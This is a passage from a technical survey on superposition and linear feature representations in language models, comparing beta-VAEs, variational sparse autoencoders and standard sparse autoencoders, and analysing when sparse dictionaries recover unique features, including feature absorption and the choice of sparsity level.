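A more elaborate decoder could do better than the ReLU. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so if at least one feature is absent and no strength is negative, only one set of strengths fits. Under those conditions, only A and B at full strength can produce the activation (½, 0.87). Garg and colleagues prove that this gap between simple and elaborate decoders is general. If a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once, non-linear methods need dimensions in proportion to k log(m/k), whereas linear probes need roughly k² log m. Doubling k therefore about doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear decoding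 and quadruples those needed for linear probes. Linear probes need more dimensions because interference from k features adds up, so each overlap has to be k times smaller. With either method, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### The beta-VAE's assumptions under superposition

A beta-VAE is designed for data with few enough factors that each can have its own coordinate. Ten coordinates were enough for dSprites. The triangle has three features but only two coordinates, so at least one coordinate must respond to more than one feature, and the disentanglement scores for the activation itself can't all be perfect.

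The prior also treats the coordinates of the code as independent. In the triangle, the coordinates of the activation depend on each other even if A, B and C are independent, because at least one feature affects both coordinates however the axes are rotated. A non-linear encoder could still produce independent coordinates, as the Darmois construction does, but those coordinates would mix the features.

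Sparse features fit a Gaussian code poorly. If a feature has strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1 makes it −0.1 when absent and almost 10 when present. A standard Gaussian practically never produces a value that large. A latent whose mean followed this feature would add about 50 nats to the KL term each time the feature appeared. The encoder could avoid this by shrinking the code, but the encoder's noise would then hide more of the feature.

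Every dSprites image has a position, a size and a rotation, so every image uses the coordinates for these factors, but most concepts are absent from most text. Elhage and colleagues guess that people with a modest public presence are mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Before rescaling, the feature in the last example has a variance of about 0.01, against 0.25 for one that is present half the time. A beta-VAE drops variation below a threshold set by β, so it would tend to lose the rare feature first, even if that feature matters a lot when it appears.

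The beta-VAE's diagonal noise gives its axes meaning by aligning them with local directions of variation, roughly as PCA does. If A, B and C are equally common and independent, the activation varies equally in every direction, so PCA does not pick out any particular axes. If A varies more than the others, the first component is A and the second is the difference between B and C. PCA can't return B and C separately, because its components are perpendicular and the directions of B and C are not.

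ICA uses more than the variance, but the standard version rescales the data and then looks for the best rotation, so it returns at most as many components as there are dimensions. It would miss at least one corner of the triangle. It can still find some meaningful directions, and Klindt and colleagues cite work from 2003 and 2010 in which it made word vectors easier to interpret. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which people tried to spot the odd word out in lists built from word vectors. Precision was 46% for singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, and 92% for a sparse code. This is good evidence that sparsity is a better guide to meaning than variance, though it doesn't show that the word vectors held more features than dimensions.

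### When individual neurons are meaningful

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes its coordinates special. One example is the element-wise non-linearity that Ferrando and colleagues describe in the feedforward part of a transformer. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with individual neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect by adding a ReLU to the middle layer of the toy network, with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was active 5% to 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and every neuron responded to several. Between these extremes, both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network. They got similar results when the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons,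 a task that requires the non-linearity. Some neurons in that network responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others, so someone looking only at their strongest activations would have thought them more specific to one feature than they were.

In these toy models, neurons were individually meaningful when the layer had a non-linearity and the features were common enough to make sharing costly.

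### Evidence from language models

Many studies have found linear representations of features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. In the best-known causal test, Templeton and colleagues (2024) increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge.

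The results depend on how researchers define the feature and which relation they test. Lee and colleagues discuss a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes identified a piece as black or white with 62% to 75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99%. In two language models, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

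Evidence for superposition in language models is less direct because nobody can count a model's true features. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in the first feedforward layer of transformers are often extremely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. Their toy models predict this if the layer handles rare distinctions, such as whether "die" is an English or a German word. But neurons would also be polysemantic without superposition if the features were rotated relative to the neurons. Sparse autoencoders find more interpretable directions than there are dimensions, which fits the superposition hypothesis, but researchers choose the number of latents in advance, so that number doesn't measure how many features the model has.

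We therefore infer superposition in language models mostly from three facts: the models handle a vast number of rare concepts, superposition is mathematically possible, and small networks learn it. This inference seems likely to be right, but we can't use it to predict the geometry. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference in a model's weights a central problem for moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

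### Features that are not independent directions

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two features. Dog breeds also split, because a dog has only one breed. A circle doesn't split, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

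Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. Experiments that altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calculations such as adding days to a date. The researchers therefore revised the superposition hypothesis to allow low-dimensional subspaces in place of single directions. Under the revised hypothesis, an activation is still a sum of features, so the results contradict only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

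They also reported that adding a time of day moved a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring day, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the output barely changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between weekdays. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between. This is strong evidence against a continuous clock in that model, although the output changed more smoothly at a late layer.

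A network could therefore store the days as seven one-dimensional features about 51 degrees apart in a shared plane. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also put mutually exclusive features in shared dimensions, where their interference does little harm because they are never active together. Exclusivity alone doesn't explain why the days are in calendar order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. When features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that the interference between active features helps to reconstruct them. This produces cycles and clusters of related concepts like those in language models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly argues that treating features as independent directions loses information about how they relate.

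Correlation between features can change which ones a network stores. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features, a and b, that always appeared together, the networks made them perpendicular if there was room. With less room, they placed the pair side by side, and with less still, they stored only the combination (a + b)/√2. A direction for "cat plus car" would then be a real part of the network, even though it looks like a mixture to a person.

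Hierarchies cause a related problem. *From Flat to Hierarchical* draws on findings that the direction for a general concept such as "animal" tends to be perpendicular to the directions for more specific concepts below it, while directions for concepts on the same level overlap. This conflicts with the paper's version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all directions are nearly perpendicular. In experiments on artificial hierarchies, existing sparse autoencoders did not represent their structure faithfully.

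Because of such cases, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that all features are universal, disentangled linear directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it accepts that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues note that the weak claim, that some features are linear, is hard to falsify because showing that one feature is not linear does not show that others aren't. They argue that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

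These proposals do not settle whether a language model has one true list of features. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function from text to a number, which allows infinitely many lists. The weekdays could be one circular feature or seven separate ones, and the feature for an Othello piece could be "black" or "mine". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that even a non-linear representation can count as linear if the features are exotic enough, so the hypothesis that representations are linear can be tested only after someone has fixed the list of features.

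## Does a variational objective work on language model activations?

A Gaussian code suits rare features badly, but a researcher could keep the VAE's noise and KL term and get sparsity another way. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with the variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE). They expected sampling each latent from a Gaussian to push features apart, making the dictionary better organised and easier to interpret. In their first write-up, they instead reported worse performance and no gain in interpretability.

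The vSAE, as Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, define it, processes an activation x in four steps:

1. A linear encoder computes a mean μⱼ for each latent. There are more latents than the activation has coordinates.
2. The model adds standard Gaussian noise to every mean, giving z = μ + ε.
3. Top-K selection keeps the K largest values of z and sets the rest to zero.
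4. A linear decoder rebuilds the activation from the values that remain.

The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL, as in a beta-VAE, except that every latent's variance is fixed at 1.

### A penalty without preferred axes

Fixing the variances at 1 cancels every part of the usual KL term except the one that depends on the means:

½ Σⱼ μⱼ² = ½‖μ‖².

With a standard normal prior and unit posterior variances, the KL penalty is half the squared length of μ, the vector of posterior means, so rotating μ doesn't change it. For example, a code with one latent at 2 and three at 0 has a KL penalty of 2 nats, and it can be rotated into a code with all four latents at 1, which has the same penalty. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values that many sparse autoencoders use, would rise from 2 to 4.

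The noise doesn't favour any axes either. Without Top-K, the expected reconstruction error for a decoder with weights W and bias b is

‖x − Wμ − b‖² + ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If we rotate the code and let the decoder undo the rotation, both terms stay the same. In a beta-VAE, the encoder can give some coordinates less noise than others, and this is what aligns the axes with local variance. A vSAE gives all its latents equal noise, so it loses that mechanism.

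Top-K selection does depend on the axes. With K = 1, it keeps all of the first code above but only one of the four equal values in the second. So unless the decoder's columns are constrained in some other way, any preference for particular axes must come from the selection step, which a standard Top-K sparse autoencoder already has. Baker and Li report that they added Top-K because the KL term alone didn't make the codes sparse.

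### Dead latents and noisy selection

Baker and Li trained vSAEs and standard Top-K SAEs on residual stream activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They report using a dictionary of 2,048 latents, with K set to 64, 128, 256 or 512. They measured explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures) and how well the language model still predicted text when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

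The vSAE preserved the model's predictions less well than the standard SAE and explained slightly less variance, except at K = 256, where the two explained the same amount. The larger difference was in the number of dead latents, which never activate. By one count, the vSAE had 1,227 active features, 82% fewer than the standard SAE's 6,970. These counts may be wrong, because 6,970 exceeds the size of the dictionary that the paper describes.

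Baker and Li blame the KL term for the dead latents. It penalises the mean of every latent, including latents that Top-K hasn't selected, and they reason that this pushes many latents towards zero until they stop activating. They think sampling is an unlikely cause because they see it only as a way to pass gradients through the network.

But sampling also adds noise to the values that Top-K compares, and the vSAE introduced the noise and the KL term together, so the comparison can't show which one made the results worse. Training one model with only the noise and another with only the KL term would separate the two effects.

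Noise can easily change which latents Top-K selects if it is larger than the gap between the latents just above the cutoff and those just below it. Suppose two latents' means differ by g and each latent gets independent noise of variance 1. The difference between their noise values then has a standard deviation of √2. The table gives the probability that the noise reverses their order.

| Gap between the means | Chance of reversal |
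|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 1.7% |

With 2,048 latents, many means may lie close to the cutoff, making the choice among them almost random. In the extreme case where selection depends only on noise and K is 256, two passes on the same token would share only about 32 of their 256 selected latents, whereas a standard Top-K SAE would select the same 256 both times. Latents that are irrelevant to the token can also be selected. If most means were near 0, the cutoff for K = 256 would be about 1.15, because an eighth of standard Gaussian draws exceed that value. A latent with a mean of 0 would be selected one time in eight, and would then add an average of 1.65 units of its direction to the reconstruction.

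A network can reduce the problem by making its means much larger and its decoder weights smaller, so that noise of variance 1 hardly matters. But the KL term discourages large means, and many sparse autoencoders fix the length of each decoder direction, which would keep the weights from shrinking. The vSAE lost only a little explained variance, so if the noise was on during the benchmarks, its selections were probably far from random. If the noise was off, the benchmarks didn't measure how much it disturbs the selection.

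However, the vSAE did better on two benchmarks that remove latents and check whether this affects the intended concept and little else. Its features also looked more evenly spread in two-dimensional plots, as the original hypothesis predicted, though such plots can distort distances.

Baker and Li thought the benchmark gains probably came from having fewer working features rather than from a better organised dictionary. They concluded that variational methods are not a promising direction for sparse autoencoders, which is a broad conclusion given that they tested one construction on one small model.

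### Learning which latents to silence

A vSAE adds as much noise to every latent, including the most useful ones, as an ordinary VAE adds to an idle latent. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VAEase, a hybrid that instead learns the variances and uses them to determine which latents the decoder ignores.

They first explain why an ordinary VAE with a linear decoder can't adapt its active latents to each input. Noise in latent j adds σⱼ²‖wⱼ‖²/γ to the loss, where wⱼ is the latent's column in the decoder and γ is the decoder's assumed noise variance. As γ shrinks during training, an active latent can keep this term from growing by shrinking σⱼ² in proportion. An idle latent has σⱼ = 1, so its column has to shrink to zero. All inputs share the same decoder, so a latent that is useful for only some inputs has to either stay active for every input or be shut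 off for every input.

This is a serious problem for language, where most concepts are absent from most tokens. A non-linear decoder could avoid it by using some always-active latents to indicate which other latents to read. Lu and colleagues argue that this needs a much more complex decoder, which could overfit the training data.

VAEase multiplies each sampled latent by 1 − σⱼ before decoding:

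z̃ⱼ = (1 − σⱼ) zⱼ.

| σⱼ | Factor 1 − σⱼ | Noise reaching an ordinary decoder | Noise reaching VAEase's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns give standard deviations. An idle latent now reaches the decoder as exactly zero, so its decoder column can stay in place for inputs that activate the latent. An active latent passes through almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues warn against simply giving the decoder σ as an extra input, because the encoder could then store the data in σ and leave z unused.

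One test used points on three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, so each point needed four latents. The ordinary VAE used 13 for every subspace, close to the 12 that all three need together. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8. A Top-K SAE limited to four latents per point still used between 7 and 10 per subspace, because it didn't use the same four for every point in a subspace.

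Lu and colleagues then trained the same methods on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model, each with 512 coordinates. They used a linear encoder followed by a ReLU, and a linear decoder. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
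| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used the fewest active latents. The same was true on embeddings of Yelp reviews, where it used an average of 16.7 active latents, compared with 30 for the Top-K SAE and 90 for the VAE. These results are good evidence that a model can use sampling and a KL term and still learn sparse codes for language model activations.

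The evidence doesn't extend to superposition, however, because the models had only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations and so couldn't have found more features than dimensions. The comparison also uses only one setting for each method. A fuller test would vary the sparsity of each and compare their errors at each level. Lu and colleagues state that interpreting the latents was outside the scope of their work. Their main theorem guarantees that VAEase's best solutions use the right number of latents for each part of the data, but not that each latent stands for one concept.

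Two of the suspected problems therefore come from how the vSAE is built. Its fixed noise can disturb the hard cutoff, and its KL term penalises latents that the cutoff has already discarded. The fixed set of active latents is a more general problem with Gaussian VAEs that have linear decoders, but VAEase's gate removes it while keeping the variational objective. Both hybrids still use a Gaussian prior, which fits sparse features poorly.

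A different prior could avoid this. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes variational sparse autoencoders with a spike-and-slab distribution, where each latent is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise follows a Gaussian. Rotating a code that is mostly zeros usually produces one with few zeros, so this prior distinguishes between axes. Its KL term has an exact formula, so training can work much as it does in an ordinary VAE. The paper applies this method to inverse problems, which recover a signal from indirect measurements, so it isn't evidence about language models.

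### Sparse autoencoders inside an image VAE

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, built another kind of hybrid. They trained VAEs with ten latents on dSprites and Shapes3D and attached sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the larger of which had 8,192 latents. They then trained the whole system while using Top-K to reduce the number of active SAE latents from 500 to 50. In a second version, they replaced Top-K with an increasingly strong L1 penalty. They counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs.

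| Dataset | Dead with 500 active | Dead with 50 active | Dead with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.2% | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| Shapes3D | 4.8% | 62.7% | 90.6% |

Training for another 100 epochs revived none of the dead latents on dSprites and only about 3% on Shapes3D. The mutual information gap was still between 0.14 and 0.23 at the end of training, which Roy and colleagues call a paradox. It seems less paradoxical because the gap describes the VAE's ten latents, while the dead latents are in the SAE's dictionary, and either can deteriorate without the other.

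The paper's claim of a fundamental limit is too strong for this evidence. The experiments used only three seeds, and for dSprites with the L1 penalty the gap was 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.248, so it may not be stable. The paper also gives two different counts, 1,188 and 328, for the latents specialised to one factor on dSprites at K = 50. More importantly for language models, the KL term applied to the VAE's latents, not the SAE's. The dead latents are therefore evidence about severe sparsity in image models, but only weak evidence about whether a variational SAE can work.

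### VAEs trained on text

VAEs trained directly on sentences have separated some broad linguistic properties. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, built two such models from transformers without using annotations. The first, ADVAE, encodes and decodes its latents through attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. It learned to represent the main syntactic roles separately, and changing a latent could change the words in one role.

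The second model, QKVAE, separates syntax from meaning. Attention matches queries against keys to decide how to combine a set of values. QKVAE uses one group of latents for the keys, which come to encode syntax, and another for the values, which come to encode meaning. In one example, changing the keys but not the values turned an active sentence into a passive one. When Felhi transferred syntax or meaning from one sentence to another, QKVAE performed as well as an earlier supervised model that used 50,000 annotated samples.

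Felhi attributes the separation to the structure of attention. In at least some text tasks, the KL term may matter less than the architecture. In separate experiments on text classification with few labels, Felhi removed the KL term and one of the latent variables from a VAE and found that neither had been useful.

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) cites other text VAEs that represent discrete linguistic factors or control properties such as negation and uncertainty. It points out that these methods learn a new model of the text, whereas a pretrained language model already has one. The designer of a text VAE can build the separation between factors into the architecture before training, but a sparse autoencoder has to find directions in activations whose geometry the language model has already fixed.

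## When does sparsity determine the feature directions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few directions, called atoms, in a dictionary that usually has more atoms than the activation has coordinates. For an activation x, the SAE computes

z = σ(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder multiplies the activation by the matrix W, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. Each number in the code z is the strength of one latent. The decoder multiplies each atom (a column of D) by the strength of its latent and adds the results to an offset b. Training fits W, D, b and c to many activations and leaves the language model unchanged.

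The original version for language models uses a ReLU for σ and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The second term is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the length of each atom at 1. Otherwise the SAE could double its atoms and halve its latents, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. If x − b is exactly 3 times one atom, the loss is lowest when that latent is 3 − λ/2 rather than 3. Later SAEs control the number of active latents more directly.

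| Type | Which latents stay active | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Those with positive values | The weight of the penalty |
| Top-K | The K largest for each activation | K |
| BatchTopK | The nK largest across a batch of n activations | The average K |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | The weight of a sparsity penalty |

An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. Many SAEs have an extra loss term to revive dead latents. Barez and colleagues report that dead latents can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

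### Early results on language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the text that activated it and use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

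SAE latents scored higher on average than principal components, independent components, single coordinates and random directions. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent components did about as well in layer 4, and SAE latents were hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. Scores also varied widely between individual latents, and the first five in one early-layer dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

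Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in the same year that SAE latents were more specific to one concept than neurons were. These results show that many SAE latents are easier to describe than the alternatives, but the latents of a different dictionary might have been just as easy to describe.

### Why sparse data reveal directions

Two independent Gaussian features of equal variance produce a round cloud of activations, whereas sparse features produce a star-shaped one. When only one feature is active, the activation lies on the ray along that feature's direction. If most features are absent most of the time, many activations lie on or near these rays.

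We can use the L1 penalty to detect the rays. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when active, and compare the true axes with axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs of axes reconstruct every activation exactly if latents can be negative, but they give different sums of absolute latent values, which the L1 penalty measures.

| Active features | Total with true axes | Total with rotated axes |
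|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

If the features are independent and equally common, the true axes have the lower average total when each feature is active on less than about 59% of inputs. Above that, the penalty favours the rotated axes.

ICA could also separate these two features, but it can't recover all three directions in the earlier triangle, whereas a dictionary can have an atom for each ray. Sparsity also doesn't require the features to be independent. Two features that never occur together are strongly dependent, but each still produces its own ray.

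### Three atoms in a plane

Consider three atoms of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (½, 0.87) and d₃ = (−½, 0.87).

The middle atom, d₂, is the sum of the other two, so an activation equal to d₂ can be coded as (0, 1, 0), with one active latent, or as (1, 0, 1), with two. Even if we know the dictionary exactly, the code is unique only when it is limited to one atom.

A Top-K SAE with K = 2 has the same reconstruction loss with either code, since both reconstruct the activation perfectly. An L1 penalty is lower for the code that uses the middle atom, because its total strength is 1 instead of 2.

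Now suppose that only the outer two features exist, with "past tense" at 0 degrees and "question" at 120. A past-tense question then produces the activation d₁ + d₃. If the SAE has a spare latent, it can lower its penalty by adding the middle atom, which represents "past-tense question". If the two features have strengths a and b, with a larger than b, reconstructing the activation from the outer atoms takes a total strength of a + b. Using the middle atom at strength b and d₁ at strength a − b reduces the total to a. The penalty therefore falls by λb each time the features occur together, and the average reduction grows with how often they do.

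The L1 penalty favours the combined atom whether or not the data contain evidence against it. If a and b vary independently, past-tense questions spread across the whole wedge between the outer directions, whereas a single combined feature would put them all on the middle ray. If a and b are always equal in these questions, the activations can't distinguish two features that sometimes occur together from three that never do.

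### Conditions for a unique code

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some weights that aren't all zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that codes with at most k active latents are unique if the spark is greater than 2k. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms that equals zero, so the spark would be 2k or less. The three atoms have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but d₁ − d₂ + d₃ = 0. Codes are therefore unique for k = 1, which requires a spark above 2, but not for k = 2, which requires a spark above 4.

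Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so theorists often use its coherence, μ, the largest absolute dot product between two atoms. Codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. For the three atoms, μ is ½, so this condition holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2. *Enforcing Orderedness* gives the weaker condition μ(k − 1) < 1, but this can't be enough, because the three atoms meet it for k = 2 even though their codes aren't unique.

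Low coherence is hard to achieve. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions can't have a coherence below about 0.033, so this condition can't guarantee unique codes with more than 15 active latents. SAEs of that size often use more than 15. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. They describe a 2026 method that fine-tunes the language model together with the SAE to keep the atoms nearly perpendicular. The resulting codes are unique, but they describe the altered model rather than the original.

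The restricted isometry property (RIP) allows more active latents. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every code z with up to 2k active latents, so the decoder roughly preserves the length of these codes. Applied to the difference between two codes with k active latents each, this means that clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. A small error in an activation then causes only a small error in its code. The coherence condition assumes that overlaps between atoms add up in the worst possible way, while the RIP considers whole groups of atoms, in which overlaps can partly cancel. But nobody can check every group of 80 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096.

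These conditions determine the code when the dictionary is known. Determining the dictionary as well requires data that combine the features in varied ways. If two features always occurred together in fixed proportions, only their sum would appear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites two recent proofs that SAEs can recover the true features. Both assume very sparse data, and one also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

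### Feature absorption

Feature absorption happens when a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a latent for a more specific concept includes part of its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on the word "short", while a latent specific to "short" does.

Suppose the two features have perpendicular, unit-length directions, p for "starts with S" and q for "short". The activation for "short" is p + q, so two separate latents have a total strength of 2. The SAE can instead point the second atom along p + q. One latent with strength 1.41 reconstructs "short" exactly, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. This lowers the L1 penalty and uses one fewer active latent. Absorption doesn't need the spare latent that the three-atom example used for the combined atom, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

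Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is. For two latents, A and B, whose atoms meet at an angle θ, he subtracts B's average from its values and rescales them so that the lowest is −1. While A is off, the range of these rescaled values must include −cos θ. If B is active only when A is, B is always at −1 while A is off, so cos θ would have to be 1 and the two atoms would be identical. After absorption, the latents are never active together, so B varies while A is off. In the example, its range includes the required −0.71.

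A related effect is feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell argues that this split probably isn't evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature, since an L1 penalty splits hierarchies whether or not the network represents them. He also shows that in the limit of very wide dictionaries, the optimal solution gives every ray of data its own atom.

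Dorrell's results describe the optimal solution to the L1 problem, which an SAE's simple encoder may not reach. But when he tested real SAEs, they satisfied his conditions on their training data and violated them more as the data became less similar to it. This is good evidence that the theory describes trained SAEs, and that some of their structure depends on the training data.

To detect absorption, researchers can compare a latent with a linear probe for the same concept. An input that activates the probe strongly but not the latent suggests absorption if another active latent's atom points partly along the probe's direction. Training the probe requires labels, so this method can't detect absorption for concepts that nobody has labeled.

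### Choosing the wrong sparsity level

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. A strict limit on the number of active latents can also cause mixing, because it can make the true dictionary reconstruct the data poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data in which they knew the features and how many were active.

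One experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at once. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When an SAE was started from this correct solution and trained further with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from it. If one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the atoms for those four gained a positive component of that feature. If the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. Superposition wasn't the cause, because 20 dimensions left enough room for all five features to be perpendicular.

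A proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for two perpendicular features and one active latent explains why this happens. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 10%, always with strength 1. If the first atom points exactly along feature 1, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both are active, and the average squared error is 0.1. If the atom tilts 22.5 degrees towards feature 2, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 slightly less accurately when it is alone, but reconstructs the input much more accurately when both are active. The average error falls to about 0.059. In this example, mixing helps as long as the features sometimes occur together. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features did not mix.

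With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often judge SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Every latent mixed features at an L0 of 5. Some also did at an L0 of 18, but many were still correct. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 recovered the features, whereas starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

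Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between atoms was lowest at the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this cosine as a guide to the right L0 for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The cosine rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted labelled concepts best in SAEs with an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

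This is fairly good evidence that those SAEs are too sparse, but the measure can't pinpoint the best L0. On one layer of Gemma, the cosine stayed low over a wide range of L0. The measure also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular, so it could give a misleading result if they overlap. There may be no single right value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become more specific while others became more mixed.

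### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Because a language model's true features are unknown, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies whether separate training runs produce similar results. The paper defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, separate runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents.

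Their impossibility theorem shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough for stable codes, because there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The proof uses four atoms in a plane, at about 0, 27, 63 and 90 degrees for one choice of its parameter. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the outer two atoms, each at strength 1, and also of the inner two, each at about 0.75. Two SAEs with K = 2 could therefore have identical dictionaries and reconstruct this activation perfectly, yet share no active latents on it.

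The theorem doesn't show that training produces such dictionaries. The dictionary in the proof is extreme, because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional space. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a 2025 result that a Top-K SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has a spark above 2k. The four atoms can rebuild every activation in their plane but have a spark of 3, so accurate reconstruction alone can't guarantee a spark above 2k. The result also uses a "round-trip condition", which presumably means that decoding any sparse code and then re-encoding it returns the original code.

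Nelson and colleagues changed the standard Top-K SAE in three ways:

- **Negative strengths.** A Top-K SAE with only positive latents often learns pairs of opposite atoms. AbsTopK keeps the K values that are largest in size, whatever their sign, so one atom can do the work of two.
- **A penalty on overlap.** They added a loss term that makes atoms more nearly perpendicular to others that are likely to be active with them.
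- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder refines its code over five steps, because a single linear step may choose the wrong atoms even when the dictionary is good.

### When should two runs agree?

Their second theorem gives conditions under which two trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes:

- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation with a small enough error.
- Both satisfy an approximate version of the RIP. It applies only to atoms that are active for one or both of two observed activations, so it doesn't cover every possible group.
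- For each atom, the data include two sets of active latents that have only that atom in common. Any two atoms also appear in separate sets with no latents in common.
- Within each set of active latents, the strengths vary enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are latents.
- The activations have limited length, and each code has the best strengths for its active latents.

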